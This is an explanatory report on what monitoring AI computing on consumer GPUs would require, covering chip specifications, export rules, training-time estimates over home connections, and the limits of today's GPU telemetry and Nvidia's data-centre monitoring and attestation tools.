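# Monitoring AI computing on consumer GPUs: what it would require and how long it would take

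## What would it mean to monitor AI use on a consumer GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out the same calculation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes, but the same chips can also run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A gaming computer usually has its GPU on a separate circuit board called a graphics card. Nvidia, the leading designer of GPUs, sells consumer GPUs, such as its GeForce RTX cards, for personal computers, and data-centre accelerators, such as the H100, for servers. AMD and Intel also make consumer cards.

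Monitoring AI use on a consumer GPU would mean that someone other than its owner could reliably determine how much AI computing the card had done, or what kind. Commercial GPUs currently offer no trustworthy way to do this, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Researchers have proposed several methods, nearly all for data-centre chips.

### The arithmetic that games and AI share

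A computer stores a scene in a game as a long list of points, which are the corners of the polygons that make up every wall and face. To work out where a point lands on the flat screen, the GPU multiplies its coordinates by a grid of numbers called a matrix. Therrien explains in *Why GPUs Are so Fast for 3D Graphics* that every corner in the scene goes through the same multiplication, so the calculations do not depend on one another and can run at the same time. With a four-by-four matrix, one point takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. A game repeats this for a great many points, dozens of times a second.

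Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI models, rely on multiplying and adding numbers. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. If V is the list of incoming numbers, W the list of weights and B a constant, the unit computes N = V·W + B, and another simple function of N determines how strongly the unit responds. Doing this for a whole layer amounts to multiplying matrices. A US Air Force Academy course text, USAFA ECE's *Linear Algebra and GPUs*, describes multiply-and-add as the most frequent operation in modern neural networks. Nvidia has added special circuits for it, called tensor cores, to GPUs including its GeForce RTX cards. These circuits work on small blocks of numbers at a time.

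Each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, the standard unit for counting AI computing. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and n columns by one of n rows and p columns takes about 2 × m × n × p FLOP, because each of the m × p results needs n multiplications and nearly as many additions.

Training sets a neural network's weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats. Inference uses the finished network, for instance to answer a question or produce a picture. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, as does much of the computation in a game. Counting the operations a gaming card performs is not enough to monitor AI, because the count doesn't show what the operations were for.

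### What separates a gaming card from a data-centre accelerator

Consumer and data-centre GPUs are closer in arithmetic speed than their prices suggest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in May 2024 that a high-end consumer GPU cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and delivered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* nonetheless puts data-centre GPUs about three times ahead in speed at training large models in 2025. Much of the difference comes from their faster memory. A chip has to fetch a model's weights before it can multiply them, and if the weights arrive too slowly, its arithmetic circuits sit idle.

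Data-centre GPUs also have better links to one another, which large training jobs need because they spread over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) notes that Nvidia reserves GPUDirect RDMA, its method for moving data straight between GPUs in different machines, for the data-centre line. Nvidia also gave the H100 a protected area for processing data that even the server's operator should not be able to read, because companies that rent other people's machines will pay for that. Gamers don't need this protection at home because they run their own machines.

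TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reports that Nvidia changed its GeForce software licence late that year to ban use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia's February 2025 driver licence keeps the ban but drops the exception. The ban is a contract term that the hardware does not enforce, and IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards for AI work.

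The most important difference for monitoring is who buys the chips. A few large companies buy most accelerators, under contracts that leave records. Shops and online sellers sell consumer cards to households, which may resell them without telling anyone.

### Who controls each layer

Anyone who wants to monitor a GPU has to decide where to put the monitor. The lowest level is the chip itself. Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. An owner would find it very hard to alter a counter or a secret key inside the chip. But the designer has to include these before the chip is made, so they can't be added to cards people already own.

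The next layer is firmware, low-level software that runs on the card and starts before the operating system's driver. Nvidia writes it and can revise it after the card is sold, but a revision has no effect until it is loaded onto the card. Under the driver licence, users may run the firmware only on Nvidia hardware and may not bypass technical limits in the software.

The driver is the program on the PC that passes work from applications to the card. Nvidia also writes the driver, but the owner chooses which version to install, and a skilled programmer can replace parts of it. For example, Nvidia's drivers stopped RTX 4090 cards from exchanging data directly with one another, although the hardware could do it. In 2024 Tiny Corp, a start-up that builds AI computers, published modified drivers that removed this block. A programmer could remove a usage counter from the driver in the same way.

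The host software sits above the driver and includes the operating system (Microsoft's Windows on most gaming PCs) and every program that runs on it. A monitor here could collect the most revealing information, such as which program is using the card, but it would also be the easiest for the owner to remove, because the owner is the machine's administrator. The last place to monitor is the network, which the household and its internet provider control. A provider might notice that someone had downloaded a large file from a site that hosts AI models, but a downloaded model can run offline.

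Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud providers' records as a form of monitoring that regulators could use now, because providers already log the type of accelerator, the chip-hours and the network traffic for billing and other business reasons. Ansari adds that these records do not cover machines that people own and run themselves, of which a home PC is the plainest example. A home PC's user is also its operator, with no provider in between, so a report that the owner cannot falsify has to originate in the two lowest layers.

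### Measuring, proving, locating, restricting

"Monitoring" often serves as a loose word for four functions that need different machinery.

An AI chip's use can be measured, much as a household meter measures electricity use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls this "metering" and describes it as recording elapsed time, arithmetic operations, power consumption and data moved to memory. Measurements that a device takes of itself are generally called telemetry, and the PC's owner controls ordinary telemetry.

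Proving identity and integrity means establishing which chip this is and whether anyone has altered its software. Some online games do something similar to keep out cheaters, using a small security chip in the player's PC called a Trusted Platform Module. A processor's cryptographically signed statement about its own identity and firmware is called an attestation. An attestation can be valid without including any information about how heavily the processor has been used.

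CNAS describes a way to verify an AI chip's location that is harder to fool than the internet address checks video streaming services use to decide which country's films to offer a viewer. Servers at known locations send the chip a short message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server.

An iPhone restricts use when it blocks the installation of an unauthorised application. Proposals for AI chips include an operating licence that a chip must hold to run at full speed.

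A single design can combine several of these. Under what CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations and slows down or stops when none is left, so the design both measures use and restricts it. Ansari describes "region locking", which disables a chip that cannot confirm where it is. Designs don't have to combine functions, though much public argument overlooks this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says the location check it supports could neither switch a chip off nor reveal what the chip computes. That is a fair description of the function, but engineering alone cannot settle whether owners would trust a manufacturer never to add another function in a later update.

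A usage report is a record of how much or what kind of computing a chip has done, sent to someone other than the chip's user. It requires both measurement and attestation, because with measurement alone an owner could send invented numbers. It does not require the chip's location or any restriction on how the chip is used.

### Why monitor, and why start with data centres?

Export control has the most political support of any reason for monitoring. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the US Department of Commerce can reliably find out who holds it, according to the think tank CNAS. In one reported case, a smuggler created a Malaysian company, bought 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, kept them in a local data centre until inspectors had visited, and then sent them to China.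 In its June 2025 report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, CNAS judged that smugglers were probably moving large volumes of chips.

Other people want monitoring so that rules on large training runs can be enforced. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also required developers to report training above a set amount of computing, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari points out that neither jurisdiction had built an independent technical check on them. Gaming cards hardly figured in these rules because the thresholds were so high. A card sustaining 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly the right order of magnitude for a fast one, would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

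International agreements would require more of the hardware, because rival states will not trust each other's claims. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and five include reporting of how much computing is used. The paper analyzes only AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer GPUs could also be used to break such an agreement.

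The remaining worry is that small groups might use a powerful GPU for automated hacking or writing malicious software without anyone noticing. This worry applies most directly to home computers because such misuse does not require a large number of chips. CNAS expects the amount of hardware needed for any given dangerous capability to keep falling, so the risk may also grow.

Even so, there are strong practical reasons to begin with data centres. Ansari gives the usual argument for regulating AI through computing power, which is that large-scale computing is detectable, governments can deny people access to it, and it comes in countable units. A gaming card meets only the last of these conditions well. It draws a few hundred watts in a house full of other appliances, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect computing facilities only above about 10 megawatts.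 Ownership is also easier to establish for accelerators. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the company that owns them. Nobody could do that for gaming cards from company documents. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that supporters of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on detecting the diversion of exported AI chips, also describe its target as data-centre GPUs.

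*Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, January 2024), an early and detailed study of building such functions into hardware, had taken this view. It recommended using these functions primarily on the data-centre chips that US export controls already covered. It allowed that some limited mechanisms "may be useful" on consumer GPUs if these came under export control in future, but favoured having chip companies make consumer and data-centre products more different from each other instead.

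That condition was already partly true when they wrote. In October 2023 the Commerce Department had extended its rules to the most powerful consumer cards, with an exception for chips that their makers had not "designed or marketed" for data centres. IAPS wanted the department to keep that distinction for the time being, and to monitor how many consumer GPUs reach China and other countries of concern and whether anyone uses them there for large AI workloads. CNAS returned to consumer cards in its December 2024 paper, which suggested a tamper-resistant cap on how fast gaming GPUs can exchange data, so that exporters could sell them freely without supplying anyone with a training cluster. Of the four functions, such a cap is a restriction, and it would not count anything or send records to anyone.

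## How much AI work can consumer GPUs do?

CNAS's suggested cap on data exchange is based on the judgement that one gaming card is far too slow to train a leading AI model, but thousands might manage it if they could exchange data quickly. Readers can check both claims against Nvidia's published specifications. The specifications are also relevant to lighter work that a single card can do, such as running a finished model or adapting one to a new task.

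### Speed, memory and links

Nvidia quotes several speeds for each chip, and the advertised speed can be eight times the one that matters for training. In its paper on the RTX 4090's design, Nvidia lists a peak speed of more than 1,300 teraFLOP/s (1 teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). That figure assumes 8-bit numbers, while developers mostly train with 16-bit ones. It also assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the developer sets half the weights to zero and the chip skips them. With 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, the RTX 4090's peak (called its "dense" peak) is 330 teraFLOP/s if it keeps running totals in 16 bits, and 165 if it keeps them in 32. Training generally needs the more precise totals because rounding errors build up over long sums, so 165 is the figure to compare with other chips.

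The H100's listed speed needs a similar correction. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, but that speed halves without sparsity, according to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet. The table gives dense speeds throughout. Its figures for the RTX 5090 come from Nvidia's Blackwell paper. Its figures for Rubin, the data-centre GPU that Nvidia now sells in racks of 72, come from Nvidia's Vera Rubin page.

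| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Fastest link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 165 teraFLOP/s | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | PCIe Gen 4, about 64 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 210 teraFLOP/s | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | PCIe Gen 5, about 128 GB/s |
| H100 (server version) | 989 teraFLOP/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Rubin | 4,000 teraFLOP/s | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | NVLink, 3,000 GB/s |

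PCIe is the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a PC, and NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. The H100 has six times the arithmetic speed of the RTX 4090, which went on sale in the same year, and a link about 14 times as fast. Rubin has 19 times the arithmetic speed of the RTX 5090 and a link about 23 times as fast. Gaming cards have become faster, but accelerators have improved more, and IAPS's 2024 estimate that accelerators would have a threefold lead in training speed in 2025 now looks low.

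### How long a training run would take

Legal thresholds give a sense of scale. California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's figure, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. No chip keeps up its peak speed through a whole training run. A reasonable allowance is 30% of the peak, the share that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes for a large data centre. One RTX 4090 then delivers

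165 × 10^12 × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

At that rate, one card would take 2 × 10^12 seconds, or about 64,000 years, to perform 10^26 FLOP. If 100,000 cards could split the work perfectly, they would finish in about 7.7 months. For 10^25 FLOP, one card would take 6,400 years and 100,000 would take 23 days. At 450 watts each, 100,000 cards would draw 45 megawatts, so housing them in one place would take a data centre large enough for satellites to spot.

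Fine-tuning a model, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples, takes far less computation than training one from scratch. The standard estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (mostly the network's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or 27 hours on one RTX 4090.

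### Why real clusters would do worse

The 7.7-month figure assumes that each card can hold its part of the job and that passing results between cards takes no time. Limited memory makes the first assumption doubtful. The usual training method stores each parameter along with its latest correction and two running averages, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A 24 GB card can therefore train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters by itself. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion. Even the 8-billion-parameter fine-tuning job would need 128 GB if every parameter were updated. Hobbyists avoid this by using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters in compressed form and trains a small set of added ones.

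Developers have to split larger jobs across many cards, and *ResBM* (2026) describes the two main ways to do this. In data parallelism, every machine holds the whole model and processes different examples, then the machines combine their corrections to the model. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only some of the layers and passes its intermediate results to the next machine. This suits cards with little memory, but the machines have to send intermediate results constantly, and *ResBM* calls compressing them "fundamentally more difficult" than compressing corrections.

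Home internet connections are much slower than the links between GPUs in a data centre. Epoch AI puts typical home upload speeds at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack, a recent data-centre system, has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second, more than 13,000 times as fast. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections, using simple data parallelism, would take roughly 5,000 years. Uploading and downloading the corrections for all 671 billion parameters once would take about eight days, and training requires about 235,000 such exchanges.

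Developers can cut this traffic by exchanging corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each node (a machine or group of machines working as a unit) trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the nodes average their results. This reduces traffic up to 500-fold, with a small loss of quality when there are few nodes. The loss grows with the number of nodes because their copies diverge. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. By extrapolation, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run.

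Extending the same curve to 100,000 nodes gives a factor of about nine, which would stretch the 7.7 months to about six years. This estimate is rough because nobody has tested the method near that scale. It is also optimistic for gaming cards, because each node must hold the complete model. A warehouse of cards on a good local network would avoid the worst delays, but the cards would still use PCIe instead of NVLink and have only 24 GB each.

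### What developers have trained over slow links

Despite these obstacles, developers have trained models of a useful size over slow connections. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model split across 64 Nvidia L4 GPUs in four regions, with links as slow as 60 Mbps. The L4 is a small data-centre card with 24 GB of memory, as much as an RTX 4090. The method restricts the intermediate results to a small subspace, so they can be described with a hundredth as many numbers. Training progressed as well as it did over a 100 Gbps network, while ordinary compression failed at the same hundredfold reduction.

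The largest recent example is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train over ordinary internet links, joining and leaving during the run. It scored broadly level with centrally trained models of similar size. Rahman reports that its machines spent 94.5% of their time computing and compressed the corrections they exchanged 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. In the earlier INTELLECT-1 run, which produced a 10-billion-parameter model, machines computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged results for 7, so they spent 84% of their time computing.

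These efficiencies would not carry over directly to gaming PCs. INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s, and a node with several large accelerators can hold a model too large for any gaming card. A case closer to home PCs is a 7.5-billion-parameter model that, according to Epoch AI, the start-up Pluralis Research trained through a volunteer network. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) tested a mixed arrangement in which participants with little memory split one copy of the model between them, while better-equipped ones each hold a full copy. This worked with modest drawbacks, but only with models of up to 1 billion parameters.

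Training over slower connections also requires more methods for reducing communication. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) concludes that a single compression method is usually enough at 1 gigabit per second or more. At about 200 Mbps, the best single method falls short by a factor of roughly ten, so the machines must also exchange results less often. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that training on very long texts has worked at 300 Mbps. Many home upload speeds are several times slower than these.

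Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest centralised runs. The compute used in internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will hold, because it does not expect internet training projects to gather enough hardware this decade.

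Opinion on the engineering is more divided. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researcher Ege Erdil calls frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* says there is no core technical obstacle, but the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. *The Real Limits of Distributed LLM Training* (2026), a self-published analysis of a design for thousands of consumer GPUs, concludes that the approach is wrong for frontier models because of bandwidth, cost, limited memory and slow machines that hold up the rest. The successful runs over home-speed links weaken the case that bandwidth alone rules out large models, but they do much less to answer the objections about memory and the number of machines.

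Much of the research on "decentralised training" has little to do with home computers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google method for training across distant data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers 23 large sites joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models is one kind of training that does suit scattered cards. The current model writes many attempted solutions, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. Machines can write the attempts separately and send back only text. INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from more than 800 nodes to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, and according to Epoch AI, the scattered machines supplied four times as much computing as the central training nodes.

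### Consumer cards' share of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI accelerators had the combined computing power of about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. Nobody publishes a matching figure for gaming cards, but the number in use and their speeds give a rough estimate. Nvidia lists dense 16-bit speeds of 41 teraFLOP/s for the RTX 3070, 58 for the RTX 4070 and 62 for the RTX 5070. Cheaper models are slower and more common. The table below is based on an assumed 50 to 150 million cards with tensor cores.

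| Assumption | Cards in use | Average dense 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents | Share of combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 million | 25 teraFLOP/s | 1.3 million | 7% |
| Middle | 100 million | 40 teraFLOP/s | 4.0 million | 20% |
| High | 150 million | 60 teraFLOP/s | 9.1 million | 37% |

The accelerator stock has grown quickly since then. If it has doubled while the number of gaming cards has stayed the same, the range falls to 4% to 22%, with a middle value of 11%. Counting only cards with at least 24 GB of memory lowers it much further. If there were 1 to 4 million of those, each about as fast as an RTX 4090, they made up 1% to 4% of the late-2025 total.

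Gaming cards may have more computing power in total than any single AI data centre, but very little of it could be used on one job. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres each had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, less than 2% of the accelerator stock. Matching one in peak speed would take 1.8 million RTX 4090s. The cards alone would draw about 800 megawatts, compared with about 210 for H100s. No one could buy, power and connect that many gaming cards at a reasonable cost.

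The alternative is to borrow consumer GPUs from their owners. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about what 49,000 RTX 4090s would deliver at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training. But the volunteers' machines did not have to keep exchanging results, as they would in training, because protein simulations divide into separate pieces. Paying people might attract far more hardware. Bitcoin's network pays its participants, and Epoch AI values the infrastructure behind it at about $30 billion.

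### The export threshold

US export rules already treat the fastest gaming cards as a concern. They rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its dense speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The highest result across number formats counts. The RTX 4090's faster 16-bit mode gives 330.3 × 16, or about 5,285, which is above the threshold of 4,800.

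The original rules of October 2022 applied only to chips that could also link to other chips at 600 GB/s or more, which no gaming card could do. The Commerce Department dropped that condition in October 2023, when it extended the rules to cards such as the RTX 4090. CNAS counts this step among the added burdens on US firms. The exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres covers only those rated below 4,800. By the same formula, the RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 and the H100 more than 15,800. The next card down in Nvidia's range scored about 3,120 in the 40 series and 3,600 in the 50 series, so at that pace it would reach the threshold in two or three more generations.

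Nvidia responded with cards for China that stay under the 4,800 threshold. The RTX 4090 D has about 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, which brings it just below the threshold, but it keeps all 24 GB of memory. The later RTX 5090 D V2 also has reduced memory, with 24 GB and a 384-bit memory connection, against 32 GB and 512 bits for the ordinary RTX 5090, according to *Micro Center lässt RTX-5090-Käufer eine Erklärung unterschreiben* from the German hardware site Hardwareluxx. At the same memory speed, the narrower connection would move a quarter less data per second, which can matter more for running language models than a loss of arithmetic speed.

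### What owners do with the cards

A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight in a conventional model. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed for a single user. A 32-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter occupies 16 GB. An RTX 5090 can read that about 112 times a second and an H100 about 209 times, so the H100 is less than twice as fast. The H100's advantage grows when many people use the model at once, because one reading of the weights can serve all of them. Model size also limits home use. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would take up the memory of eleven RTX 5090s.

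Some AI use happens within games. Nvidia's Blackwell paper describes a lighting technique that trains tiny neural networks during play, and another technique that generates more natural-looking faces. Other owners rent out their cards or put them in small research clusters. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented computing, has a page offering the RTX 4090.

The amount of memory on a gaming card is partly a commercial choice. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* explains that Nvidia uses the same chip design in the RTX 5090 and in the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB. The Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards for AI make use of the fact that a chip can support more memory than its gaming card ships with, and resellers have offered RTX 4090s with 48 GB, twice the original amount.

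Demand for AI has also changed who buys the top cards. The RTX 5090 launched in early 2025 at about 2,100 euros, and Hardwareluxx found that the cheapest new one in Germany cost almost 6,000. It attributes the increase to a memory shortage and the card's usefulness for AI. In the United States, the retailer Micro Center has begun asking buyers to declare who will use the card, where and for what, and to promise not to export it. The form follows government guidance from 2025, but the law does not require it, and it does not show the retailer how the card is used after the sale.

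Regulators currently miss little frontier training by not monitoring gaming cards. They miss more inference and fine-tuning, because a single card at home can do both and training thresholds don't cover either. The fine-tuning job described above uses about one two-millionth of the computation at which the EU's extra duties begin. Training could also shift to gaming cards. Rahman argues that rules aimed at large clusters become less effective if developers can spread training over smaller ones, and gaming cards are an obvious choice when accelerators are hard to get.

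Hardwareluxx reports that in October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man with moving about $300 million of Nvidia hardware, including RTX 4090s and 5090s, to China through Malaysia and Singapore. At $6,000 each, that sum would buy 50,000 RTX 5090s, which together would have less than 0.1% of the combined peak speed of the world's accelerators in late 2025. With perfect networking and enough memory, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in just over five weeks.

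## What do consumer GPUs record today, and why is that not usage tracking?

An RTX 5090 measures how busy it is, how much power it draws and how much of its memory programs are using. Those readings would help someone determine whether a smuggled card was training a model. But the card doesn't send them to anyone, and many cover no more than the last second.

### What the card measures

The driver gathers readings from sensors and counters on the card, and other programs can look them up through a software library. Programs can use Nvidia's library, the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), to find the card's utilisation, memory use, temperature, power and clock speeds, and which processes are using the card, according to the *NVML API Reference Guide*. Nvidia's command-line tool nvidia-smi prints the same kind of information as text. For its Radeon cards, AMD has ADLX, a library for Windows,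 and AMD SMI, a library and command-line tool for Linux. Many gamers know these readings from Windows Task Manager or an in-game overlay.

Utilisation measures time rather than the amount of work done. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi defines it as the percentage of the last sample period, which lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, in which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. A kernel that kept only a few of the card's thousands of cores busy could therefore produce a reading of 100%. Memory utilisation is likewise the share of time in which the memory was being read or written, however little data moved.

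Gaming cards also offer fewer readings than data-centre chips, and the tool prints "N/A" for readings a card does not support. Nvidia's manual describes the information available for most GeForce cards as "very limited", and Nvidia's *NVML API Reference* (2026) describes NVML's support for GeForce and RTX cards as limited.

The chips have more detailed performance counters, which show how busy their separate circuits are. Game developers read these with a profiler, a tool for finding what slows a program down. Nvidia lists the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series among the cards that work with its Nsight Graphics profiler, and rules out profiling only on the GTX 10 series and a few similar cards. Gaming cards therefore already contain at least some of the measuring circuits a usage monitor would need.

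How long a reading lasts depends on where the system stores it. The table draws on Nvidia's manual and Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, a page about data-centre monitoring that describes the energy counter. Some GeForce cards don't provide every reading in the table.

| Reading | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | The last sixth of a second to one second | Until the next sample |
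| Traffic through the PCIe slot | The last 20 milliseconds | Until the next sample |
| Energy used | The total since the driver loaded | Until the driver reloads |
| Per-program accounting | Run time and resource use of each computing program | Until newer entries overwrite it or an administrator clears it |
| Lifetime memory errors | All errors the card has detected | Indefinitely |
| "Black box" run time | Total time the driver has been running | Stored on the card |

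Per-program accounting is the closest thing to a log of what the card has done. It keeps a program's figures even after the program ends. But an administrator, usually the owner on a home PC, has to switch it on. The list of programs also has a fixed length, so on a busy card new entries eventually overwrite old ones.

The last two rows use the InfoROM, a small memory on the card that keeps its contents when the power is off, so a GPU can keep a lifetime count. On chips from the Ampere generation of 2020 onwards, even an administrator cannot use nvidia-smi to clear the count of memory errors. The black-box entry in Nvidia's manual does not specify a product line, so it is unclear whether GeForce cards keep that record. If they do, it would show how long the driver had been running, which on a gaming PC mostly reflects how long the computer has been on.

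### What the makers' desktop programs send

Card makers receive some data from gaming PCs through separate desktop programs, the Nvidia app and AMD Software: Adrenalin Edition, which update drivers and adjust game settings. These programs can send diagnostic data, which typically describes the PC's parts, its software versions and settings, and any crashes. AMD's data-sharing scheme, the User Experience Program, is optional.

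Under Nvidia's (2025) privacy policy, users can see the data the company has collected about them, correct it, have it erased or withdraw consent for future uses. Those terms are reasonable for crash reports, but they would defeat the purpose of a usage record meant for a regulator, because someone who had trained a prohibited model could ask the company to delete the evidence. Owners can also install a driver without the desktop program, or block the program's internet connection.

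Diagnostic data can still be useful when many owners refuse to share it, because a company looking for the cause of a crash only needs reports from enough PCs to see a pattern. But if a regulator wanted to find a few people doing dangerous work, it would need reports from those people, who have the strongest reason to refuse.

### Why the readings do not amount to a usage report

Suppose the owner of an RTX 4090 runs the 27-hour fine-tuning job described earlier and then restarts the PC. At its full 450 watts, the card would use about 12 kilowatt-hours. An energy counter would show this total until the restart, then reset to zero. The card keeps no lasting tally of work done, so it would then look much the same as one that had been idle all week.

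A tally of operations would need almost no storage. A 64-bit counter that recorded them in billions would take up eight bytes, and an RTX 4090 running at its dense training peak would need more than three million years to fill it. Nvidia would still have to decide what to count, connect the counter to permanent memory and keep the owner from resetting it.

The readings also lack a signature that anyone else could check. An owner can send someone the output of nvidia-smi as a text file, but the recipient cannot tell that file from one the owner typed by hand. nvidia-smi can also print each card's globally unique identifier, which helps an owner keep track of several cards. The identifier doesn't authenticate a report, because anybody who has seen it can copy it into a false one. A signature would depend on a secret key that never left the chip.

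No agency or company runs a server to which gaming cards are expected to report their AI work, and no register links each card's identifier to its current owner. Without such a register, a recipient would not notice a missing report, and could not tell whether a card that sent no report was broken, switched off, sold abroad or hidden.

The hardest gap to close is that every reading passes through software on the host computer, which the owner controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* points out that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on a GPU. The owner could also replace the NVML library with a version that returns invented numbers. A permanent tally would be little use if the owner could stop the driver from updating it, and software on the PC that signed the readings would also sign any false ones it received. The H100,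 a data-center GPU, has the same gap, since the paper notes that it has no sealed log either.

### How Nvidia's data-centre tools work

Data-centre operators have better reasons than gamers to monitor their GPUs. They may own thousands, an idle GPU wastes money, and one overheating GPU can hold up a job that runs on many others. Nvidia offers these operators two main monitoring tools.

Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) runs on the operator's own servers. It collects readings from groups of GPUs, checks their health and produces statistics for individual jobs. A sample report in Nvidia's *Feature Overview* covers a job that ran for 110 seconds, used 15,758 joules, drew 150 watts on average and occupied at most 213 megabytes of memory. An operator could use such figures to bill a customer, but they are reliable only if the operator switches on recording before the job begins.

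Fleet Intelligence sends readings off-site to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The operator installs a small program called an agent on each server and enrols the machine. The agent streams readings from DCGM and other tools to the service, and the operator views the results on a dashboard. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia offers the service free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. It also gathers anonymous data about faults, which it plans to use to predict failures.

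The agent collects much more than utilisation. Nvidia's list includes each server's name and public internet address, and each GPU's serial number and firmware version. The agent also regularly measures power, temperature, memory use and the share of time the tensor cores were active. It separately measures tensor-core work on 16-bit numbers, which is common in training, and on integers, which is common when running compressed models. It also records the share of time the graphics circuits were active, which Nvidia says can indicate whether a GPU is doing graphics or pure computing.

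Fleet Intelligence also includes attestation, which works as follows:

1. The agent asks the GPU for "measurements". In this context they describe the GPU's firmware and configuration, and have nothing to do with how hard it has been working.
2. The GPU signs them using certificates stored on the device, which rest on Nvidia's root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
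4. NRAS compares the evidence with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the card's firmware.
5. NRAS returns a pass or a fail, and the dashboard shows the result.

Nvidia runs the check daily or whenever the operator asks for it. A pass is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. But the agent collects ordinary readings, such as utilisation, through software on the server, and Nvidia's account of the attestation process does not include them in the evidence the GPU signs. An operator could therefore feed the agent false utilisation figures while the server still passed the integrity check.

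Since version 1.5 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, a customer can request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, according to the release notes. The signature lets a third party confirm that Nvidia issued the report and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the agent sent Nvidia accurate data.

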